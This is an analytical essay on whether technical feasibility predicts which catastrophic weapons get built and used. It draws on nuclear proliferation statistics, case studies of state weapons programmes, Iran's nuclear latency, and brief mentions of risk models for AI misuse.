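# Does technical feasibility predict which catastrophic capabilities are realised?

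## What feasibility means, and what lies between a possible technology and a catastrophe

A catastrophic capability is the ability to cause death or damage on a mass scale, whether or not anyone uses it. Nuclear and biological weapons are the standard examples, and some researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could give more people such capabilities. Attempts to foresee these dangers often begin with technical feasibility, which is whether a given actor could build or do something with the knowledge, materials, money and time it can get. Feasibility matters because people can't use a weapon that nobody can make. It is much less clear that feasibility also predicts which weapons people will build and use.

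Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 acquired arsenals. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to develop them. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the programme's products included agents with enhanced virulence. Both kinds of weapon were feasible, so feasibility alone cannot explain why most of the states capable of building nuclear weapons went without them while the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons it had formally renounced.

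### Three meanings of "feasible"

Part of the trouble is that "feasible" can mean three things. It can mean that physics allows a weapon, that the richest state could build it by hiring thousands of specialists and absorbing years of failure, or that a particular actor, such as a small country or an armed group, could build it at a price it can afford. Many things that physics allows are beyond any superpower today, and twenty people with a rented workshop could not build much of what a superpower can.

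Only feasibility for a particular actor bears directly on who might do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* contrasts nuclear weapons, which only a large state or something like one could make even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software, which a single person could exploit. A hostile state may be able to do harm with biological information that a would-be terrorist lacks the money, equipment or skill to apply. A forum post, *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, recommends treating capability as a matter of degree, expressed as a cost, rather than as something an actor either has or lacks.

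People who claim that a weapon is feasible often shift between meanings of "feasible". A well-funded laboratory demonstrates a technique, and commentators then discuss it as though a small group could repeat the work. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* finds this habit in debates about bioterrorism, where people focus on what would follow if research fell into the wrong hands and give too little thought to how likely that is.

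Experts can make the same mistake. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Wigner correctly judged that physics allowed the bomb, but he underestimated the effort required to build it, for which the United States happened to have the resources.

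*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a ladder to represent how far an actor is from being able to cause harm. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI may add others, and the actor still lacks whatever the missing rungs represent. A technology that adds the same rungs for everyone may therefore complete the ladder for a professional team but leave an amateur far from the top.

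### From possibility to harm

Realisation, the path from possibility to harm, has three stages: someone pursues the capability, makes it work, and uses it to serious effect. A project can end at any stage. Some governments decide not to start, some funded programmes fail, and some working weapons sit in storage for decades. A statement about whether a technology "happened" should therefore specify the stage. For example, several states have built nuclear arsenals, but only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war.

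Political scientists divide the conditions of any act into opportunity (being able to do it) and willingness (wanting to do it despite the drawbacks). Terrorism analysts use nearly the same pair under other names. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, count a person or group as a threat only if it has both the intent and the capability to damage a target. Both conditions must be met again at each stage. For example, a government may want to own a weapon as a deterrent but have no wish to fire it.

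Four factors can keep a possible technology from moving from one stage to the next. The most obvious is the burden of the project itself, which uses money, time and skilled people, and exposes its members to discovery and punishment. While it works on an exotic weapon, an armed group also gives up attacks it could have carried out with guns and explosives.

Organisational capacity is a group's ability to recruit people, to manage, fund and hide a long project, and to combine its parts. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the requirements for a nuclear weapon, along with physicists, chemists and money. Even the United States was slow to organise. Researchers at first could not interest the armed services in an atomic weapon, and an official committee on uranium accomplished little. By Dennis's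 account, real work began only in 1940, with the arrival of the engineer and administrator Vannevar Bush and a new defence research body.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues rather than from written instructions. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can pass on in documents or computer files, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers about it, yet physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from somebody who had trained there.

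Researchers disagree about how high a barrier tacit knowledge is. Dennis thinks that lacking it will probably not stop a weapons programme, though it will cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay the result. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, go further. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense become "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something close to reinventing them. On that view, a technology can become less feasible over time. Dennis's other example suggests that it can also become more feasible without any new discovery. A standard method for copying DNA at first depended, in each laboratory, on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories could later buy a machine to do it.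 Tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier once manufacturers have built the skill into the equipment.

Incentives are the rewards an actor expects, such as security and prestige, and the penalties, such as sanctions or retaliation. They affect both the decision to start developing a capability and the decision to use it. Policies can target incentives directly. For example, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, propose preventing states from developing and using biological weapons by shaping their intentions.

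These factors are not independent. A government that badly wants a weapon will spend money on plants, train engineers and set up an organisation to run them, so its capability is partly a product of its motive. Researchers who find that capable states built more weapons therefore have to ask whether the capability or the motive came first.

### Expected harm as a product

Risk analysts often join opportunity and willingness in a single formula. In its simplest form:

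Expected harm = N × a × s × D

N is the number of actors who want the outcome. Some of them may never try, so the formula multiplies N by a, the share who do. That share falls when actors expect to fail, fear punishment or have an easier weapon available. The chance of success, s, covers everything from assembling a team to reaching the target. Technical feasibility has its most direct effect on s, which also depends on organisation, secrecy and the strength of the defences. D is the damage if the attempt succeeds, which depends on the target and on how well the victims respond.

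Because actors differ so much, the calculation makes sense only if it is done separately for each type of actor and the results are then added up. If the groups most eager for mass killing are incompetent and the most competent states do not want it, multiplying average eagerness by average competence would give a level of harm that no real actor is likely to cause.

Versions of this product appear in several fields. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 works on terrorism risk and finds that they generally define it by threat, vulnerability and consequence. For AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Counting attempts per actor suits cybercrime, where one gang may attack repeatedly.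 It also makes it possible to distinguish new attackers whom AI could draw in from existing ones whom it could help work faster. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates a similar product for each route to harm, then weights it by the exposure that results from how a model is released.

If any term in a product is zero, the product is zero, so an attack causes no harm if nobody attempts it or nobody can carry it out. For this reason Murray and colleagues object to safety rules based only on an AI model's capabilities, which are a source of risk but don't account for how attackers behave. In a companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), none of the four terms was the main source of the estimated increase in risk.

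The terms also affect one another, so feasibility can matter more than its single place in the formula suggests. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, built an earlier chain of the same kind and pointed out that a group is more likely to try when it thinks it can succeed. When a technology becomes easier, the share of actors who attempt therefore rises along with the chance of success. The number who want the weapon may also rise, because groups compare weapons partly by difficulty.

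Bunn's paper also shows how much the estimated risk depends on the modeller's starting assumptions. Some earlier models took it for granted that someone would be willing to attempt a theft. They gave every site holding potential bomb material a fixed probability of theft, so the calculated risk rose in step with the number of sites. Bunn assumed that a limited number of groups would make a limited number of attempts, which made the risk depend much less on the amount of material in the world.

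When an act requires many steps, an actor succeeds only by passing all of them. *Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk in a world with many weak actors and few powerful ones, where more power improves an actor's odds at every step. Small disadvantages compound across the steps, so the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, so making an easy step easier changes little. These results follow from assumed curves, not from a record of attacks, but they explain why help with one part of a task may have almost no effect or a very large one.

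We should not expect such formulas to give trustworthy numbers for rare events. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, published estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. The paper recommends using the models to find where experts disagree, which is a more modest use and probably the right one.

### What it would mean for feasibility to predict

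Everything that people have built was, by definition, feasible when they built it. The fact that all past catastrophes involved feasible technologies therefore shows only that feasibility is necessary, not that it guarantees the outcome. Testing whether feasibility predicts realisation requires the share of feasible things that somebody went on to realise, which is about one in three in Fuhrmann and Tkach's nuclear count.

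Even a sound statistical comparison can mislead. Comparing all the world's countries will show that feasibility correlates with nuclear arsenals, because countries without the means can't build them. A harder test is whether, among countries that had the means, those with greater means built the weapon more often or sooner.

Feasible cases are also hard to count, because a weapon that somebody could have built but didn't may leave behind no factories, budgets or memoirs. Anyone who reasons from well-known examples will therefore overestimate the share of feasible weapons that get built. Secret programmes have the opposite effect because they hide weapons that exist, and some technologies that look like examples of restraint today may still be built.

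### The technological imperative and its rival

The technological imperative is the hypothesis that whoever can build a weapon or technology sooner or later will. It treats feasibility as very nearly sufficient. A related idea appears in the philosophy of technology, where the French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that the search for efficient methods had come to dominate modern society. In *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, Ogilvie-White (1996) describes a family of "technological determinist" hypotheses, according to which each country will produce nuclear weapons as soon as it is able. She traces several gloomy forecasts to them, including President Kennedy's warning that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. A country that is able to build nuclear weapons but hasn't would refute the "as soon as it is able" version, but not the "sooner or later" version,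 because it could still build them later.

The rival view is that states' motives determine whether they acquire nuclear weapons. It developed among international relations scholars who were dissatisfied with determinism and asked why states wanted these weapons, usually assuming that governments act rationally. Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested both views statistically. His results contradicted the imperative, and he concluded that political and military factors explained states' decisions to acquire or forgo the bomb.

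However, it is hard to base a theory on motives. Analysts have to infer them, and if they infer the motive from the decision to build, the explanation is circular. Predictions based on motives identified in advance have also been wrong. Ogilvie-White recalls that in 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer expected Ukraine to keep the nuclear weapons on its territory because it feared Russia. Ukraine instead agreed to hand them over in return for American aid and security assurances.

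The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* disputes the view that attacks are rare for lack of motive. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If that is correct, technical difficulty is stopping many would-be attackers, whereas if motive is what is missing, few such people exist and more accessible means would add few attacks. The very small number of past attacks fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires cases in which the means became accessible while motives stayed roughly the same.

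## Nuclear weapons: statistical studies of who could build them and who did

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented test of whether actors able to build a catastrophic weapon go on to build it. The plants are large, the programmes are few, and historians know roughly when most programmes began, so researchers can list the countries that had the means and check what each one did. However, only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, and much of the disagreement among researchers comes from having so few cases.

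### Capable countries and armed countries

To test the technological imperative, Meyer needed a measure of capacity that did not depend on whether a country had already tried to build a bomb. His measure, which the political scientist Scott Sagan describes in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, combined ten indicators of a country's industry, raw materials and skilled workforce, such as steel output, electricity supply and uranium deposits. Meyer used stand-ins for what he could not observe. He assumed a country had enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and enough specialists in electronics and explosives if it manufactured cars, or if it assembled them and also made radios and televisions. By this measure, 34 countries could have built nuclear weapons in 1982.

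Meyer also compiled a list of past decisions to start weapons programmes. If the imperative were true, those decisions should have followed capacity, but they did not. His count of capable countries is also evidence against the imperative. By 1982 no more than eight countries had built or tested a nuclear explosive, less than a quarter of the 34 he counted as capable. In the four decades since, only Pakistan and North Korea have joined them.

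The later count by Fuhrmann and Tkach, of 31 capable countries and 10 builders, allows a fuller calculation. The world has roughly 190 countries, so their figures give approximately this table:

| | Built nuclear weapons | Did not build them |
|---|---|---|
| Had the capacity at some time, 1939–2012 | 10 | 21 |
| Never had it | 0 | about 160 |

None of the 160 countries that lacked the capacity to build a bomb built one. Of the 31 that had the capacity, 10 did (32 per cent), compared with about 5 per cent of all countries. Capacity therefore helps to predict which countries built a bomb, but only by ruling out the 160 that never had the means. A forecaster who expected every capable country to build a bomb would have made 21 mistakes, compared with 10 for a forecaster who expected no country to build one.

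The zero in the table follows almost directly from how researchers usually measure nuclear latency, a state's capacity to make nuclear weapons. They check whether the state has plants that can produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, and a country must have such a plant before it can make its own bomb. The 32 per cent is the more informative result, and it could still rise because some of the 21 may yet build weapons.

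### Starting a programme and finishing one

Most statistical work since 2000 uses country-years as its unit, so that France in 1950 and France in 1951 are separate observations. This lets researchers account for time and other differences between countries, which a simple count of countries ignores. They ask which characteristics in one year are associated with a decision to start a weapons programme in the next.

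The political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke applied this method to the years 1939 to 1992 in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). They cut Meyer's ten indicators to seven because they judged resources such as steel and construction workers too widely available to limit any country. A country scores one point each for uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production and electricity. Its total, from zero to seven, is its latent capacity.

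Their model has two stages. The first estimates whether a country has a weapons programme, and the second whether it possesses weapons. They estimated the two together because countries with programmes are not a random sample. An unusually determined government is more likely both to start a programme and to finish it, so researchers who studied only countries with programmes could wrongly attribute the effects of determination to something else.

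Jo and Gartzke found that technological capacity and security threats both helped to explain which countries had nuclear weapons programmes. For possession of the weapons, the important factors were security, economic resources and domestic politics. One likely reason technology mattered less for possession is that nearly all the countries that try to build nuclear weapons already have a fair amount of it, so differences in technology explain little about which of them succeed.

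Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), divided the path to nuclear weapons into three stages. A country explores nuclear weapons if it seriously considers them, pursues them if it takes important steps such as a cabinet decision or the development of dedicated technology, and then acquires them. They too found that both means and motives mattered. Richer and more industrial countries were more likely to advance through these stages, and so were countries that faced military rivals or had no great power to protect them.

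Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used Way's updated records to study a narrower kind of capacity, civilian nuclear power programmes, which train engineers and give governments reactors that produce plutonium as a by-product. If feasibility drives events, countries with such programmes should seek weapons more often. But Miller lists 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued the bomb. Several of them, including Finland, Japan, and East and West Germany, faced threats in their regions.

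Miller then compared how often countries started weapons programmes from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction did so in 0.51 per cent of country-years, compared with 0.20 per cent for the rest. If those rates held constant for thirty years, about 14 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second would start a programme. However, when Miller counted only reactors in operation, countries with reactors had a slightly lower rate than the rest, 0.17 per cent compared with 0.25 per cent.

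These percentages are based on very little evidence. There were only 15 new weapons programmes in about 6,200 country-years, and the higher rate of 0.51 per cent is based on four of them. One of the four is Iran's, which began while the country's power programme was dormant. Without Iran, the association is much weaker.

Countries with reactors also tend to be rich and industrial, which could explain both the reactors and the weapons programmes. Miller allowed for this in nine statistical models, and the effect of energy programmes was not distinguishable from zero in any of them. In a model that controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 1.4. Industrial capacity, a yes-or-no measure that Singh and Way had based on steel and electricity, multiplied them by 7.24.

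That second figure is the clearest estimate of how much broad feasibility matters. The effect is large, but it multiplies a very small probability. If a country without an industrial base had a one in a thousand chance of starting a programme in a given year, a country with an industrial base would have a chance of about seven in a thousand.

Miller also looked at the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (38 per cent). Counting North Korea as having an energy programme widens the gap to 50 per cent against 28.5 per cent, which shows how much a single judgement can change the results in data of this kind. Only 7 of the 17 succeeded overall, so more than half of the governments that had the will to start and at least some of the means ended without a weapon or have not yet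 built one. Poor management accounts for some of those failures.

Miller argues that the link is weak because a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but riskier to pursue. Reactors attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence services and inspectors. They also depend on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government caught seeking weapons could therefore lose its electricity supply. Governments created much of this risk deliberately because they feared that feasibility would lead to weapons, and their precautions weakened the link. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the recipient's nuclear facilities, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992.

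*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow and Robert Brown, examined technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. Its results are less reassuring. Since 1972, countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes for making and handling reactor fuel, have been significantly more likely to seek weapons. This is compatible with Miller's finding, because fuel-cycle technology is much closer to a bomb than a power station is. A government that already wanted a bomb would also ask for this kind of help, so the help may not be what led these countries to seek weapons.

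### Can any of these variables predict?

A variable can have a large estimated effect in past data and still be of little use for forecasting. By the mid-2010s, political scientists had reported more than thirty supposedly significant causes of nuclear proliferation, several times the number of countries that had built the bomb. Mark Bell examined them in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) summarises his methods and replies to them.

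Bell used three techniques. Extreme bounds analysis estimates a variable's effect alongside many different combinations of other variables, to check whether the effect persists. Many published findings appear only when the researcher happens to choose certain combinations. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and tests its predictions on the rest, which guards against models that fit past cases closely but predict new ones poorly. A random forest repeatedly divides the data into smaller groups and can detect complicated patterns, such as a threat that matters only to rich countries.

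Most of the variables failed these tests, and none consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The elaborate models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. This is less surprising because proliferation is so rare. In Miller's data, a forecaster who answered "no new programme" for every country in every year would have been right 99.8 per cent of the time, which leaves very little room for improvement and only 15 cases to learn from.

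Measures of threat, alliance and type of government also did badly in Bell's study, so his result does not show that motives matter more than feasibility. Bell accepts that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect. Some causes work indirectly, and others are hard to measure. A threat, for example, affects policy only after leaders have perceived it.

Solingen and Malnight agree with much of this and say that most experts already knew it. They mainly object that the statistics omit domestic politics or measure it badly. Solingen's theory is that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment for their political survival give up nuclear ambitions, because a weapons programme would put both at risk. Quantitative studies try to measure this using the ratio of a country's trade to its national income. But South Korea's President Park turned his country towards exports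 in 1964, when it still traded very little, so the ratio would not have shown the change. They think that comparing cases closely would identify such causes better than running more regressions. They may be right, though a theory fitted to a few well-studied countries also needs testing on new ones.

Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) were more hopeful about prediction. In *Predicting Proliferation*, they used similar machine-learning methods to look for "triggers", the conditions under which countries with latent capacity are most likely to move to a full weapons effort.

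The causes may also have changed over time. Most studies assume that whatever led countries to seek the bomb in 1945 still did so in 2010. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow tested this by training models on one period, testing them on others, and then moving the training window along. If the causes were stable, a model should predict about equally well in every period. He concluded that the underlying dynamics had shifted. He had suspected this because nuclear technology had become easier to obtain, the strategic environment had changed, and an international system to discourage proliferation had emerged. If he is right, an estimate such as Miller's 7.24 is an average over different periods and may describe none of them well, including the present.

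### What counts as capacity

All these results depend on which countries the researchers call capable, and the published numbers vary widely. Sagan traces the common claim that about forty countries could build nuclear weapons to a 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei said that by some estimates forty countries or more had the know-how, which would be worrying "if they have the required fissile material". Others dropped the condition. The Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability", and Greenpeace announced that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months.

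Academic counts have similar problems. When Richard Stoll updated Meyer's list to 1992, the number of capable countries rose from 34 to 48. But Stoll also dropped Meyer's requirement that a country have uranium, because he assumed that any country could buy it. Some of the apparent spread of capability may therefore have come from this change.

The indexes also rank some countries implausibly. In Jo and Gartzke's data for 2001, North Korea lacked three of the seven components and ranked below Trinidad and Tobago, although it had already separated plutonium and would test a bomb five years later. South Africa ranked below Egypt, which had two research reactors, even though South Africa had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Sagan argues that these rankings arose because political scientists counted what was easy to count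 and ignored the plants that make fissile material.

Mistakes like these can make feasibility look like a worse predictor than it is. If many of the "capable" countries could not have built a bomb, their failure to build one is not evidence of restraint. This is a good reason to prefer Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of 31 countries to the longer lists.

Sagan also distinguishes two meanings of "capable". Self-sufficiency is whether a country could eventually build a bomb with no outside help, which no country has done. Even the United States drew on scientists from Germany and allied countries. Latency, in his stricter sense, is how quickly a country could build a bomb if it decided to. Estimates of latency also vary. One engineering study he reviews estimated about four years for a country that already had a pilot enrichment plant, assuming American levels of competence. Sagan doubts that any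 general measure of latency is possible, because countries starting from the same technical position may take very different lengths of time.

A 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues allows a rough check on whether countries that could build nuclear weapons sooner were more likely to do so. They sorted the countries without nuclear weapons by how long it would take to make one. Nine had access to fissile material and could, by their estimate, finish within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa went on to build a weapon. Another fifteen had a reactor and needed about four years. One of these was Israel, which by most accounts was already armed. Of the other fourteen, only Pakistan built a weapon. The remaining countries had no nuclear infrastructure and needed at least six years. They included North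 Korea, which later built a weapon.

One of the nine countries closest to being able to build a bomb did so, as did one of the fourteen in the next group and one of the more than a hundred others. Countries with some nuclear infrastructure were more likely to build one. Among those countries, being closer made little visible difference, but the exact fractions are weak evidence because each group had only one builder.

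The most serious difficulty is that countries develop capacity partly because they want weapons. In five of Miller's cases (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), the country began building power reactors only after it had started a weapons programme. A researcher who compared countries without checking dates could have counted all five as evidence that reactors lead to weapons. To that extent, the association between capacity and weapons exaggerates the effect of feasibility.

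No measure of feasibility is both independent of motive and a good guide to what a country could do soon. Industrial indexes are less contaminated by motive, because countries build steelworks and power stations for many reasons unrelated to bombs, but they are poor guides to near-term capability. Enrichment plants are a much better guide, but a government with nuclear ambitions would also build them. The industrial measure in Miller's model had a large effect despite having little to do with nuclear motives, which suggests that feasibility in the broad sense causes some attempts and is not merely a by-product of wanting the weapon.

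### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is meant to limit both countries' ability to build nuclear weapons and their desire for them. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty might therefore reduce the desire for a bomb while spreading the ability to make one.

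Jo and Gartzke concluded that treaty members were less likely to start programmes, but that the spread of technology outweighed this benefit, and they judged enthusiasm for the treaty "misplaced". Sagan shows that this conclusion has little evidence behind it. Jo and Gartzke had no data on how nuclear knowledge spread, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. That variable rises every year whatever happens, so it cannot show that the treaty spread anything, or even that knowledge was what changed.

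Members of the treaty start fewer programmes, but some of that difference must come from who joined, because governments that don't want nuclear weapons give up least by signing. Kaplow avoids part of this problem in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) by looking at how members' behaviour changed between 1968 and 2010. They were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. He argues that each government is willing to comply as long as the others do, and that a good record of compliance reassures them all. A more dangerous period could also produce both the violations and the new programmes. If Kaplow is right, restraint by one country lowers the demand for weapons in others, an effect that a measure of each country's technical capacity would miss.

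### Stopping short of the bomb

Some of the 21 countries that could have built nuclear weapons and did not may have got what they wanted from the capacity alone, so their choice was not necessarily self-denial. If rivals know that a country could arm itself quickly, they may treat it more carefully, an effect political scientists call latent deterrence. The country also avoids the sanctions and expense of an actual arsenal. On this view, greater capacity can reduce the desire for a weapon, which is the opposite of what the technological imperative predicts.

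Fuhrmann and Tkach found that countries with latent nuclear capacity were less likely to be the target of military disputes, which is preliminary evidence that the capacity deters them. But capable countries also tend to be rich and have strong allies, so the capacity itself may not be what protects them. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence is most likely to work when a country can make fissile material, can reassure others that it is not bent on arming, and faces stakes high enough to make its threat believable. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are especially well placed.

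Iran tried something similar in much worse circumstances. After the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work and reimposed sanctions, Iran had little other leverage. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, it began to exceed the agreed limits in small steps in 2019, and went further when those steps failed to change American policy. Here motive led to capacity, although the immediate aim was a bargaining position. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon, was one or two weeks.

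Iran's position at the nuclear threshold did not protect it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days and, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), destroyed or badly damaged all its known enrichment plants except one, at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA the day before the bombing began, and inspectors have never seen it. Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats the case as a test of latent deterrence, because the fighting of 2023 to 2025 was the first regional conflict in which Iran stood at the nuclear threshold. On the Texas National Security Review podcast *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer said he was confident that no country would want to copy Iran.

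Fuhrmann's conditions suggest why latency failed to protect Iran. Iran could make the material for a bomb, but it could not persuade Israel or the United States that it would stop there. When a country is that close to a bomb and that widely distrusted, its enemies have a reason to attack before it finishes. Iran's case is therefore evidence that latency is unsafe for distrusted countries, but we can infer much less from it about Japan or the Netherlands.

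Analysts disagree about what Iran will do next. The Soufan Center's *Unraveling the Regime?* (2025) argued that the strikes gave Iran an incentive to move from latent capability to finished weapons, which would protect its government more reliably. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the attacks had set back but not eliminated Iran's capability, but that rebuilding the programme would not by itself give Iran a nuclear deterrent. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that by November members of Iran's parliament were debating a change of nuclear doctrine and withdrawal from the NPT. In the same month, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss renewed inspections while under threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear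 agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium since the June 2025 bombing.

The strikes have thus probably made a bomb harder for Iran to build while giving it more reason to want one. If Iran now builds one, a stronger motive would be the natural explanation, because it held back in early 2025, when it had more known plants. If it doesn't, the outcome will be harder to interpret, because the strikes affected both its means and its motives.

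## State weapons programmes: what was pursued, what was dropped and what went unused

Most governments that began seeking nuclear weapons after 1954 ended up without them, but the statistics don't show what happened inside their laboratories and ministries. There are too few biological, chemical and radiological programmes for statistical analysis, so historians and political scientists have studied individual programmes. Their case studies can be compared on whether the weapon was feasible for the state, what it cost, whether the state had the organisational capacity to build it, and what incentive the state had to finish and use it.

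### Why later nuclear projects did worse

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that nuclear projects fail mainly because of bad management. He counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, those with a clear commitment from the top of government to produce a bomb. Miller also counted seventeen, but his count starts in 1954 and uses a looser definition. All seven projects on Hymans's list that were launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote in 2013, and those three took about seventeen years on average.

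If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have done better, because by then much of the basic science was public and smugglers were selling sensitive equipment.

Hymans considers two other explanations for why nuclear weapons projects failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have hindered them, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and inspectors and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's large nuclear project until after the 1991 Gulf War. Lack of money doesn't explain the failures either, because Iraq failed after spending about a billion dollars, and the states that failed had a higher average income per head when they started than those that succeeded.

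His own explanation is that scientists need to control their own work. In the American, Soviet, British and French projects, experts made the main technical decisions, even under Stalin. Many later projects were in states where the ruler's personal authority counted for more than rules or professional standing. Such a ruler can easily overrule scientists, promote flatterers and demand impossible deadlines, and he is more likely to interfere the more he wants the bomb.

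China is only an apparent counterexample. Mao's government had little respect for experts, but General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the bomb project, protected his scientists from politics and described himself as their servant. China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms and badly disrupted the country's nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that with a merely competent manager, China would probably not have had a bomb by then, or for another decade.

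Saddam Hussein's scientists began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor in 1981. Years of distrust and bullying wore down their enthusiasm, and by 1991 they had made no highly enriched uranium. Libya bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant, along with bomb blueprints, from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. When inspectors came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in its packing crates. Argentina's President Perón gave a laboratory to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his experiment.

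A government that wants the bomb may also fail to get it because its scientists don't want to build it. Yugoslavia sent many young researchers to Western laboratories, where they learned nuclear science and found that leading physicists disliked weapons work. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers emigrated, and some who stayed campaigned against the project.

Management probably does not explain the whole pattern. The strongest industrial powers went first, so most of the later cases were weaker states. American pressure did much to end the South Korean and Taiwanese efforts, whatever the quality of their management. Observers may also judge a project badly managed because it failed. And North Korea, where nothing prevents the leader from interfering, tested a bomb in 2006. Hymans accepts that such states can succeed, but argues that they usually take longer and fail more often.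 Delay matters because it leaves more time for a war, a new leader or foreign pressure to end the project.

### Biological weapons: cheap materials and scarce skill

Unlike a nuclear programme, a biological weapons programme needs no enrichment plant, and most of its equipment has civilian uses. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that this has misled analysts into thinking biological weapons are easy to make. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. She concluded that the main barrier is expertise, much of it tacit. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and skill with one does not carry over well to another.

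By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures, the United States spent about $700 million on biological weapons over 27 years and got a small arsenal, while the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion over some sixty years. Neither sum is large for a superpower. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb alone cost well over $1 billion, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that both countries got much less than they should have for the money.

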